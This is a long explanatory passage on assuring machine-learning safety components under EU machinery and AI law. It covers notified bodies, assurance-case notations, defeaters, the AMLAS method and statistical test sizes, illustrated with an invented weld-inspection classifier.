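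A high-risk category belongs in Part A if, for example, it has no harmonised standards or the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain. Part A includes "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" (quoted in Baker McKenzie, 2025). The regulation does not define "self-evolving".

Wolny and colleagues, several of whom work for German federal authorities, think the term covers only systems that go on learning in use, so a model that stays fixed after training would fall outside Part A. Locherer and colleagues think it could also cover any model that "evolved" during training. The testing company Intertek (2025) likewise warns that the term covers more than many technologists would assume. The narrow reading seems more natural because the regulation's technical requirements refer to a learning phase of the machine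 itself, but this is weak support.

A fixed detector that falls outside Part A still belongs in Part B, which lists protective devices that detect people. The possible outcomes for the camera unit are as follows.

| Type of model | Part of Annex I | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on learning in use | A | Always |
| Fixed after training, broad reading of "self-evolving" | A | Always |
| Fixed after training, narrow reading | B | Yes, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement and the builder applies them fully |

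For now, the company needs a notified body under either reading, because no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation, as the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. In April 2026 the Commission had not yet published its first decision citing standards of any kind under the regulation. Once suitable standards are available, only the narrow reading would let the company assess a fixed detector itself.

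The Commission's guide to the regulation may settle the question. According to the compliance firm IBF Solutions, the Commission planned to publish it in the last quarter of 2026 and had released draft chapters on some technical requirements in October.

#### What the notified body does

Locherer and colleagues set out three procedures the company can choose from. In a type examination, the notified body examines a specimen of the product and its documentation, and the company then makes sure every unit matches the specimen. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses the company's quality system. Under unit verification, it examines one individual product, which makes little sense for a camera unit sold in large numbers.

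A notified body must be a third party. It must not design, sell or use the kind of product it assesses, or offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. Its managers' and assessors' pay must not depend on the number of assessments or their results. This is stricter than the independence requirement in ISO 26262, which allows the assessor to be a colleague from another department.

Notified bodies have also agreed on some guidance. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), a type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, and a company can obtain one before January 2027 for use from that month. If a forklift maker builds a self-evolving detector into its own truck and does not sell the detector separately, the notified body assesses only the detection system, not the whole truck. Someone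 must still show that the brakes respond in time.

It is less clear who is competent to do the assessment. The guidance would let a machinery notified body examine AI without full designation under the AI Act if it met some of the act's conditions on expertise and independence. But the guidance relies on a part of the act that, since July 2026, no longer applies to machinery. Locherer and colleagues also mention a possible shortage of notified bodies for AI safety components, so the company would do well to ask early.

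#### What changed in July 2026

Until July 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The July amendment moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex where sectoral law takes over. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change was proposed late and long remained contentious.

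The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given to it by law. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products take effect. They must also reflect the AI Act's duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has harmonised standards for AI, builders may rely on the ones written for the AI Act. This is little help so far, because preparation of those standards has been delayed, which is one reason given in the amendment for postponing the rules.

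The new requirements will apply to AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk, but it is also unclear which safety components fall in that class. A safety component is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. Wolny and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a fixed detector would no longer be high-risk once a harmonised standard covered it. A recital in the July amendment, however, implies that a product can contain a high-risk system even if its maker uses a procedure based on standards. But that recital concerns the part of the annex from which machinery has just been removed.

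In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade-union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the two-year wait. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise the driver's colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the brake never engages, and no record exists that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

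Even so, the Machinery Regulation gives some protection from January 2027. Faults and errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and EUROGIP stresses that the essential requirements apply in full even without AI standards. Ståhl and Romani's point about the missing record is strong, however, because the regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions, and to keep the data for a year, only if the machine's behaviour is self-evolving. On the narrow reading, this duty would not cover the camera unit. Even where the duty applies, the data are only for demonstrating conformity to an authority that makes a reasoned request, so the driver has no right to them.

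The wait is due more to the postponement than to the move, because the AI Act's requirements won't apply to AI in other products until August 2028 either. The move adds the risk that machinery will come under those requirements later than other products if the Commission is late with its delegated act.

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act requires an assurance case. The company must compile technical documentation and may organise it as a safety case, but a notified body cannot reject the unit merely because there is no safety case.

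### Fixed measures or a case-by-case argument

Rules for AI could take the form of tables, as they do for ordinary software, or they could require each builder to argue its own case. Adler and Klaes presented their proposal for the second approach, assurance cases, at a workshop in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. The participants came from industry, the statutory accident insurers, commissions for occupational safety and standardisation, and working groups on safety and AI. Adler and Klaes wrote the published summary themselves, and it does not show how many people held each view, so it is useful mainly as a list of the difficulties.

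Fixed measures would work by adding tables of recommended techniques for collecting data, training and testing at each integrity level. The advantages are that a builder knows before the project starts what it will have to show, and a small company faces the same list as a large one. Adler and Klaes themselves accept that a checklist takes less reasoning and so can be faster and cheaper.

Besides the missing benchmark for effectiveness, they object that a standard hides its argument for safety. The people who wrote it had reasons to think its measures would make a product safe, but the text leaves those reasons out, so users may not notice when they stop being true. ISO 26262 was written for fairly simple safety functions. A driver-assistance system can misjudge the scene without any fault, and the car industry needed another standard, ISO 21448, to deal with that. Wolny and colleagues similarly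 complain that neither the EU's Machinery Regulation nor its AI Act explains why meeting all the requirements would make a product safe.

Fixed tests can also be misleading when a sensor uses a learned model. Locherer and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes industrial sensors, give the example of a test in which a sensor has to detect a black cylinder. This is a fair check of a conventional sensor's detection capability, but a learned model could learn to recognise the cylinder itself, and passing would then be little evidence that it can detect people. They suggest that the assessor could keep a representative set of test data that the builder has never seen, or supervise the project closely during development. Either would cost more than a standard test.

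Under the ExamAI proposal, the builder first argues that ordinary software could not reasonably do the job. The builder then shows that the rest of the system limits the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable, for instance through plausibility checks. The last step is to argue that the builder has made the model's dangerous failures as rare as reasonably practicable, and that they are rare enough to meet a stated target. For the forklift, the first step alone could change the design, because a simple laser scanner that stops the truck for any obstacle might be good enough.

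The workshop's main concern was that different assessors could reach different verdicts on the same case, since there are no agreed criteria for accepting a case. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but a review that Adler and Klaes cite found no plausible justification for relying on any of them to decide whether to deploy a critical system. Guides to structuring the argument also differ. A builder could therefore do good work and still fail because of which assessor it got.

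Trade secrets were also a concern. A supplier could hide the details of its part of a shared case, but then fewer people could check it for mistakes. People who know both safety engineering and data science are also extremely rare. Locherer and colleagues expect small companies to have the most trouble, since large ones can spread the cost of tools and methods over many products.

ExamAI ended by recommending experimental spaces for trying the approach, support for organisations that help write standards, and a change of culture in which safety engineers move away from checklists and AI developers accept more rigour. Progress in machinery has been slow. Wolny and colleagues, including Adler, reported in 2025 that no detailed safety case for AI in machinery was available. They also concede that following the existing guidance does not ensure that a notified body will accept the result. They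 now propose a public reference example that anybody could criticise.

On this evidence, tables are still the better choice for the hardware and ordinary code around the model, where engineers have decades of experience with them. For the model itself, a table would make the assessment predictable, but nobody would know how much it improved safety. Adler and Klaes suggest a compromise: the law would fix the first steps of the argument and make the resulting claims requirements. Every builder would then have to support the same main claims, but could choose evidence that suits its technology.

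The maker of the camera unit cannot wait for that. Before training starts, it can ask a notified body which claims and tests the body will want to see. The ban on consultancy stops the same body from helping to design the case, so a company without its own safety specialists will have to hire them elsewhere.

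## Setting the claim and drawing up the argument

A builder needs a draft of the argument long before most of the evidence exists, so that it can ask an assessor which claims and tests will count. The builder can tell from the draft what evidence to produce, and the assessor can tell what to expect.

Early drafts of the argument have gaps where the smaller claims do not yet establish the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest marking each gap with a dummy claim, "something missing here", that has no evidence behind it. Work can then continue, and the gap stays visible until somebody closes it. Some systems will need more redrafting than others, because builders of general-purpose models discover many of the models' abilities only after training, and an outside supplier may update a model without notice (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to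 Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*).

The steps are to describe the system and its operating conditions, identify the hazards, decide how much safety depends on the AI component, write the top claim, and break it down. The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how the steps fit together. A company makes pipework for a nuclear plant and takes a radiograph (an X-ray picture) of every weld. A trained classifier marks suspected defects on each radiograph, and a human inspector then examines the radiograph and accepts or rejects the weld.

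### The system and its hazards

Adelard recommends looking at the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component. Here the system includes the X-ray equipment, the scanner that digitises the film, the classifier, the inspector's screen, the inspector, and the procedure that keeps a rejected weld out of the plant. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) warn in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that the system boundary is often wider than engineers expect, because AI systems become embedded in the organisations that use them. For example, if the classifier saves time, managers may give each inspector more films to read, and the inspector's workload then affects safety.

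The company writes down these operating conditions:

- butt welds in stainless-steel pipe with walls 10 to 30 mm thick
- films from one type of scanner that pass an image-quality check
- qualified inspectors who read at most 80 films a shift
- one version of the classifier, with one setting for how suspicious a mark must look before it raises a flag

Films that do not meet these conditions go to two inspectors, who work without the classifier. The company needs this rule because somebody will eventually feed in a film of a thicker pipe.

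*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines two established methods to find hazards and trace their causes. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the design part by part and asks what would happen if something were missing, late or different from what the designers intended. In fault-tree analysis, engineers start from a hazard and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If they know how often each failure occurs, they can calculate how often to expect the hazard. They can also start from an acceptable rate for the hazard and calculate how often the AI component can be allowed to fail.

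The main hazard in the example is a pipe in service with a missed defect, because a crack can grow until the pipe leaks or bursts. The team's questions lead it to several causes. The classifier may fail to flag a defect, or the inspector may dismiss a correct flag. The flag may also appear on the wrong film, or arrive after the inspector has signed off the weld. The last two causes have nothing to do with machine learning, so a team that studied only the model would miss them.

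### How much safety should rest on the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for putting as little trust as possible in the AI component. They argue that good test results are not enough for engineers to rely on a critical system; engineers must also know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Since nobody knows these things about a trained model, they would treat it as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its behaviour during operation. They want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) develops the argument at greater length and describes several suitable architectures.

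One such check is a monitor that compares the system's state with a permitted range and intervenes when the system is about to leave it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) divides the argument for a monitor into two main claims: its guards (the parts that do the checking) detect when the system may leave the permitted range, and the monitor then takes a recovery action that works. The templates exclude AI from the guards because the guards need more assurance than the component they monitor, and a learned model could make their behaviour impossible to verify. On a forklift, a laser scanner with a few lines of ordinary code could stop the truck whenever anything comes too close, regardless of what the camera's model outputs.

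This works well when checking is much easier than doing the task. A few lines of code can't check whether a classifier has missed a crack, because a program that could do that would make the classifier unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may need AI of its own to perceive anything, but ask that it be diverse, meaning built differently from the component it watches, and demonstrably more reliable. To demonstrate that, the builder has to show that a learned model is reliable, which is the task the architecture was supposed to avoid. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) also recommends diversity, but advises weighing it against the added complexity and the extra openings for attackers.

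A backup is a separate way to do a job when the main one fails. The welding company's backup is two inspectors who can read the films if the classifier is out of order. But a backup helps only if someone notices that it is needed, and nothing alerts anyone when the classifier misses a defect.

That leaves the human check. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 1 defect in 10, and the classifier misses 1 in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 1 defect in 1,000 would get past both. But a faint crack is hard for both to see. If the inspector misses half the defects that the classifier misses, 1 in 200 gets through. Automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine's output, makes the figure worse. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss it as a weakness of human review. After months of seeing the classifier find every defect, an inspector may hardly look at an unmarked film, and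 then nearly 1 defect in 100 gets through.

The company could avoid relying on the classifier by having inspectors judge each film before they see any flags. The inspectors alone would then have to meet the safety target, as in the 2023 nuclear trial, where the regulators advised setting the AI's probability of failure to 1. At the other extreme, inspectors could look only at flagged films, and any defect the classifier missed would go into service.

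The company chooses a middle course, in which inspectors look at every film with the flags showing, but the safety argument assumes that they find none of the defects the classifier missed. Safety therefore rests partly on the classifier, and the company has to set a limit on how often it may miss a defect.

### The top claim

A top claim needs an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is acceptable. The criterion "as low as reasonably practicable" keeps builders improving their systems, but it is not enough on its own. A sign reader that misses one stop sign in 200 may be the best that anyone can reasonably build and still be too unreliable for a self-driving car. A fixed limit on risk rules out such a system. Dong and colleagues suggest another criterion, that the new system be at least as safe as a comparable system without AI, or as a person doing the same job. To use it, the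 builder has to know how well the existing system or the person performs, and many companies have never measured this.

The welding company has a fixed limit because the engineers who calculated the strength of the pipework assumed that inspection would miss at most 3 in 100 defects of 3 mm or longer. The top claim is that, in the stated operating conditions, the risk of a weld failing in service because inspection missed a defect is acceptably low, meaning that inspection meets this limit.

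The company then divides the 3 in 100 between the classifier and the inspectors. The classifier may miss 1 defect in 100. Of the defects it flags, inspectors may dismiss 2 in 100. The total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298, just under the limit. Most of the allowance goes to the inspectors, so even with a perfect classifier, 2 in 100 defects could go undetected.

The resulting safety requirement is that the classifier must miss at most 1 in 100 defects of 3 mm or longer, shown at 95% confidence. Showing this takes about 300 test defects, even if the classifier finds them all. The requirement counts only films that show a defect. Dong and colleagues instead measure reliability as the probability of misclassifying a random input, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in use. That measure is sensible in general but would mislead here, because if only one film in 1,000 shows a defect,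 a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

### Two ways to draw the argument

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the overall claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE).

A volunteer group in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains GSN, and the current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The notation has six main elements.

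| GSN element | What it holds | In the weld example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The classifier misses at most 1 in 100 defects of 3 mm or longer |
| Strategy | How the author breaks a goal into smaller goals | Argue over each way a defect could get through |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The classifier's test report |
| Context | Definitions and the conditions of use | The list of operating conditions |
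| Assumption | A claim taken as true without support in this argument | The X-ray equipment is properly calibrated |
| Justification | The reason for choosing a strategy or a criterion | 3 mm is the shortest defect that the strength calculation treats as significant |

The standard includes a six-step, top-down drafting method from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at the University of York. Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) already contained it. The person drafting the argument states a goal, defines the terms and conditions it depends on, and sets out a strategy for supporting it and the basis for that strategy. They then write the smaller goals that the strategy produces, and repeat the process until each goal is simple enough for evidence to support directly.

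GSN shows clearly what an argument takes for granted, because assumptions and context have their own symbols. Adelard notes that an author can use an assumption to mark something as uncertain or to show that another party is dealing with it. For example, the welding company assumes that the X-ray equipment is calibrated, because a contractor looks after it. An assessor can go straight to the assumptions and ask who has checked each one. GSN also lets authors mark a goal as undeveloped, as SCSC explains, which is useful in an early draft. But an author may place smaller goals under a larger one without a strategy, which leaves readers to guess why the smaller goals are enough.

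The only basic elements of CAE are claims, arguments and evidence. Lee and colleagues describe the argument as the rule that connects a claim to the smaller claims or evidence below it. CAE also offers five standard building blocks to keep authors from inventing a new kind of argument at every step. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues report in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019) that the blocks came from a study of real safety cases.

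| CAE block | What the step does | In the weld example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague term with a precise one | "Acceptably low" becomes at most 3 in 100 |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim about a whole into claims about its parts | The workflow splits into the handling of films, flags and rejected welds |
| Substitution | Replaces one thing with another that is equivalent for the purpose | Test films stand in for the films inspectors will see in use |
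| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Two miss rates give the total |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a recorded result to the claim it directly supports | The test report supports a claim about the test |

CAE blocks show which type of reasoning an argument uses, and each type has its own weak point. An assessor can ask whether the two things in a substitution are equivalent and whether the list of parts in a decomposition is complete.

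### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence or reasoning does not adequately support the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. If the company tested its classifier on the wrong kind of weld, that undercuts the claim about its miss rate, which may still be true, whereas a batch of missed cracks rebuts the claim.

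The search for defeaters is central to Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of CAE. They worry about confirmation bias, because people who write an assurance case are trying to support the system and tend to read the evidence in its favor. The method therefore requires writers to look for defeaters systematically and record each one with its answer, much as safety engineers keep a log of hazards. The doubt may prove mistaken, or the builder may have to change the system or the argument. A doubt that remains is called a residual doubt, and somebody must examine it and decide whether to accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the builder to know its remaining doubts, though not to reach certainty.

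Assurance 2.0 also requires each step to state why it holds. In many existing cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the smaller claims are all true, the larger one must be true. This usually requires an additional claim, called a side claim. Suppose an author argues that a system is safe because the builder has controlled each of nine hazards. The step needs a side claim that there are no other hazards, which needs its own evidence.

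The builder may never be able to prove such a side claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the starting points of an assurance case are plausible rather than certain, so a deductive argument can still have a false conclusion. But the strict structure puts the doubt in one sentence that an assessor can challenge, and it also helps with automation. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a way to analyse such cases with a logical reasoning program.

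The demand for precision applies to evidence too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures along the way don't count, so they change the claim to N successive successes and no other failures. More generally, an author should ask whether the same evidence would also be likely if the claim were false. One formula they mention for this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true (p) with its probability if the claim is false (q):

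(p − q) / (p + q)

The formula gives a value close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the welding company tests its classifier on 50 defects and it finds them all. If the classifier misses 1 defect in 100, the chance of finding all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If it misses 5 in 100, the chance is only about 0.08, and the formula gives 0.77. But if it misses 2 in 100, which is also too many, the chance is about 0.36 and the formula gives only 0.25. The test is therefore good evidence against a miss rate as high as 5 in 100, but poor evidence that the classifier meets the requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question informally, without numbers.

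Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a counter-case, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. When they proposed it, there was little evidence for this idea or the rest of their method. They reported some success in training engineers and managers and in research projects, but had not yet evaluated counter-cases. GSN has since also added notation for challenging parts of an argument, according to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021).

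### The argument for the weld classifier

Here is the company's draft before it has run any tests. The evidence listed is what it plans to produce.

- Claim 1: In the stated operating conditions, the risk of a weld failing in service because inspection missed a defect is acceptably low.
  - Step (concretion): "Acceptably low" means that inspection misses at most 3 in 100 defects of 3 mm or longer.
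  - Side claim: The pipework can tolerate that many missed defects, and any shorter ones. Evidence: the strength calculation.
  - Claim 2: Inspection misses at most 3 in 100 defects of 3 mm or longer.
    - Step (calculation): 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298.
    - Side claim: A defect can get through only if the classifier misses it, an inspector dismisses the flag, or the workflow loses something. Evidence: the hazard study.
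    - Claim 3: The classifier misses at most 1 in 100 of these defects.
      - Step (substitution): The test films stand in for the films in use.
      - Side claim: The test films and defects are representative of those in use. Evidence: a comparison with the plant's weld and repair records.
      - Claim 3.1: The classifier met the limit on the test films, at 95% confidence.
        - Step (evidence incorporation): The test report for the installed version.
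        - Side claim: The test labels show where the real defects are. Evidence: a record of how specialists made the labels.
    - Claim 4: Inspectors dismiss at most 2 in 100 correct flags.
      - Step (evidence incorporation): A trial with the plant's own inspectors.
      - Side claim: Inspectors behave in the trial as they do in normal work. Evidence: the trial's design.
    - Claim 5: The workflow loses no films, flags or rejected welds.
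      - Step (decomposition): Every film reaches the classifier, every flag reaches the inspector on the right film, and no rejected weld enters service.
      - Side claim: These are the only places where the workflow could lose a defect. Evidence: the hazard study.
      - Evidence for the three parts: software tests and an audit of the procedure.
    - Claim 6: Claims 3 to 5 stay true for as long as the classifier is in use.
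      - Something missing here.

The company can already see that it needs a trial with inspectors, which a team focused on the model might have left out, and that nobody has planned how to watch for changes. Claim 3 will need a fuller argument about data and training, and AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a pattern for it. If tests establish the miss rate and the dismissal rate with 95% confidence each, cautiously adding the two 5% doubts leaves only 90% confidence in the total, so the company may want larger tests.

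An assessor reads the draft and the first results, and raises three defeaters.

The first is undercutting. To get enough defects for the test, the company made some on purpose, by leaving out filler metal or trapping slag in the weld. These may be larger and clearer than accidental ones, in which case the side claim that the test defects are representative fails. The company compares the two groups and replaces the clearest artificial defects with real ones from old repair records. It still has no examples of some very rare defects, so it arranges ultrasonic checks on a sample of accepted welds, then records the gap as a residual doubt and accepts the risk.

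The second defeater is rebutting. During a pilot, ultrasonic checks find 40 defects of 3 mm or longer, of which the classifier had flagged only 34. The six it missed were all tight cracks at an angle to the X-ray beam, which barely show on film. The test had not revealed the problem because specialists had labelled the defects from the same films and could not see the cracks either. More training on these labels would not help. The company removes weld types prone to such cracks from the operating conditions and inspects them with ultrasound instead. It also relabels the test films using ultrasonic results.

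The third undercuts claim 4. In the trial, a third of the films showed defects, and the inspectors knew they were in a trial. In normal work, perhaps one film in 1,000 shows a defect. If the classifier also flags 5 in 100 clean films, inspectors will see about 50 false alarms for every real defect and may get used to dismissing flags. The company repeats the trial during normal work, adding films with known defects without telling the inspectors which ones they are. It also sets a limit on false alarms, because they turn out to affect safety as well as cost.

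### Faults that show in a draft

An assessor can find several common faults before any evidence arrives. One is a vague top claim, such as "the classifier is safe and reliable". Nobody could say what result would prove it false, and two readers may interpret it differently. Guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, says each goal should be a single, unambiguous statement that is either true or false. "Safe and reliable" fails because it combines two claims.

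An undefined system boundary is harder to spot because the assessor has to notice an omission. The assessor can imagine an accident and look for where it belongs in the tree. In the example, a network fault that delays a flag until after the inspector has signed off the weld belongs under claim 5. A draft that covers only the classifier has no place for that fault, so every claim in it could be true while the defective weld goes into service.

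Some builders draft a case for compliance instead of safety. Its claims name standards and procedures, and its evidence is certificates, training records and signed checklists. MOD classes evidence about the process followed or the competence of staff as indirect. Such evidence is useful because careless work is a good reason to distrust a test report. But the company could follow every procedure and still build a classifier that misses angled cracks. The draft should name the hazard and explain how following the standard controls it.

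To check a decomposition for gaps, the assessor assumes that all the smaller claims are true and tries to describe a situation in which the larger one is false. Suppose the draft had split claim 2 into only two parts, the classifier's miss rate and the inspectors' dismissal rate. Both could be within their limits while a jammed scanner skipped every tenth film and the procedure passed those welds by default. Inspection would then miss at least 10 in 100 defects, and no test of the classifier or the inspectors would reveal it.

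## Producing the evidence

The welding company claims in its draft argument that its classifier misses at most 1 in 100 defects of 3 mm or longer. A test report alone can't support that claim, because a reader also has to know where the test films came from, who labelled them and whether the developers had already seen them. AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, covers both the tests and this background. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development.

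### The six stages of AMLAS

The guidance is for builders, but each stage ends with claims the builder has to support, and an assessor can use those claims as a checklist.

| Stage | What the builder produces | What an assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety requirements for the component, with descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Whether the requirements follow from the system's hazards and allow for backups and people |
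| Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, with results that validate them | Whether a model that met them would do its part in keeping the system safe |
| Data | Data requirements, three separate datasets, a log of decisions and validation results | Whether the data match the operating conditions, and where they have gaps |
| Learning | A chosen model, a development log and internal test results | Why the builder chose this model, and whether test data leaked into training |
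| Verification | Results for every safety requirement and a log of the methods | Whether the testers were independent and covered enough conditions |
| Deployment | The integrated system, a log of expected errors and integration test results | Whether the rest of the system notices the model's errors and copes with them |

The team may repeat the process several times, because a failure during verification can require it to collect more data or even rewrite a requirement.

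At the scoping stage, the requirement should not mention machine learning. In one example from the guidance, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. A common mistake is to describe the component but not its surroundings. For instance, a model that predicts deaths in intensive care is very sensitive to which patients the hospital admits there, which depends on how many beds are free. AMLAS also explicitly assumes that the requirements handed down from the system level are correct, so an assessor who reads only the component's case could approve a well-made component that meets the wrong requirements.

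The builder then translates the requirement into something a test can measure. "In their correct position" becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. This translation can lose some of the requirement's meaning. For example, a single accuracy figure counts all errors equally, although reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is far more dangerous than reading it as 30. AMLAS always requires robustness as well as performance, meaning that the model must also do well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data.

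Data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Completeness is hard to achieve because the number of combinations grows quickly. For a model that reads 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction give 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and the builder has to say which ones are missing and why that is acceptable. Good overall results can mask an imbalance in the data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Label accuracy also affects a model's performance. In a study of retinal images, the same model made 30% fewer errors once three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote.

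The three datasets are for development, the developers' own tests, and verification. A separate team collects the verification data, looks for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keeps the data hidden from the developers. If the developers saw it, they could train the model to get those particular examples right without fixing the general weakness.

During learning, the best-known problem is overfitting, where a model does well on its training data but badly on new data. Leakage is harder to spot. If the welding company photographs one weld ten times and splits the pictures between the training and test sets, the classifier is tested on a weld it was trained on. The log should therefore show how the team divided the data, as well as why it chose this type of model and these settings.

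Verification needs at least one test or mathematical proof for every safety requirement. Evenly spaced tests can miss narrow regions where the model fails, so testers who find an isolated failure should gather more data around it. Problems at deployment often come from the simulator. For example, it may leave out stray reflections from a laser scanner, and then the integrated system behaves differently in a real building.

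The guidance also describes a pedestrian detector that is right 80% of the time on a single camera frame, in a system that uses the majority result from several frames. If the errors were independent, the majority result from five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a person the detector misses in one frame is likely to be missed in the next, and the real gain could be much smaller.

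The developers of AMLAS published the 2021 version before trying it in case studies. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists driving systems to which researchers have since applied AMLAS or similar methods, including a pedestrian emergency braking system and part of Baidu's self-driving software. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error from rewards. This work suggests that teams can follow AMLAS, but not that doing so makes components safer.

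### Burton's four categories

A builder could complete all six stages and still not know whether the evidence is enough. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) complains that safety engineers have described processes and argument structures without giving detailed criteria for the evidence. He also complains that machine-learning researchers have improved single measures without showing that the improvements together make a system acceptably safe. Burton sorts the evidence by its place in a causal chain. Limits in the training data or the design leave weaknesses in the model, certain inputs trigger a weakness and produce an error, and the error causes harm if nothing stops it.

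The first category is direct measurement of the failure rate. The builder runs the system on a sample of inputs within the operating conditions and divides the number of failures by the number of inputs. This evidence bears most directly on the safety claim, but the result depends on the sample, and nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input will occur in service.

The second category, evidence about the model's weaknesses, makes it safer to extrapolate from the sample. It includes how errors are spread over the inputs, which conditions trigger them and how easily small disturbances change the output. If the welding company knows that nearly all its classifier's misses are tight cracks at an angle to the beam, it can work out how the miss rate would change in a plant with more of these cracks, which it couldn't do from the overall rate alone.

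The third category covers measures that act during operation, such as plausibility checks, a second sensor or a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The evidence is the proportion of dangerous errors that the measure catches, shown separately for each type of error. If 1% of outputs are dangerously wrong and a check catches 90% of those, 0.1% get through. The builder can't apply that 90% to types of error the check wasn't tested on.

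The fourth category is measures taken at design time, such as better training data, a different type of model and narrower operating conditions. Burton says the builder should use them when the other evidence is not convincing, and then measure again to see whether they worked.

The target for one category can also depend on the others. Burton notes that in pedestrian detection, later processing can often filter out false alarms, but it is harder to recover a detection the model missed. It may therefore make sense to design a model that misses fewer people, even if it raises more false alarms. Even a good combination of evidence leaves what Burton calls a "leap of faith" from the measurements to the system's real failure rate, and the aim is to make that leap as small as possible.

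### How many test defects are enough

Suppose the classifier misses a fraction p of all defects, and each test defect is an independent trial, so that the result on one doesn't change the odds on the next. The chance that it finds all n test defects is (1 − p)^n. The company can claim a miss rate of at most p at 95% confidence if

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

This means a classifier with a miss rate above p would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

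This gives 29 defects for p = 10%, as for the British weld-inspection target, and 299 for p = 1%. A quick estimate is 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If the classifier misses one defect, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one miss:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

For p = 1%, the number of defects rises from 299 to 473. With two misses it is 628.

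A classifier that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail the test. The builder therefore has to know how likely a good classifier is to pass.

| True miss rate | Chance of no misses in 299 | Chance of at most one miss in 473 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

A classifier with half the allowed miss rate would still fail either test most of the time. If the company expects a miss rate of about 0.1%, it is probably worth finding the extra 174 defects.

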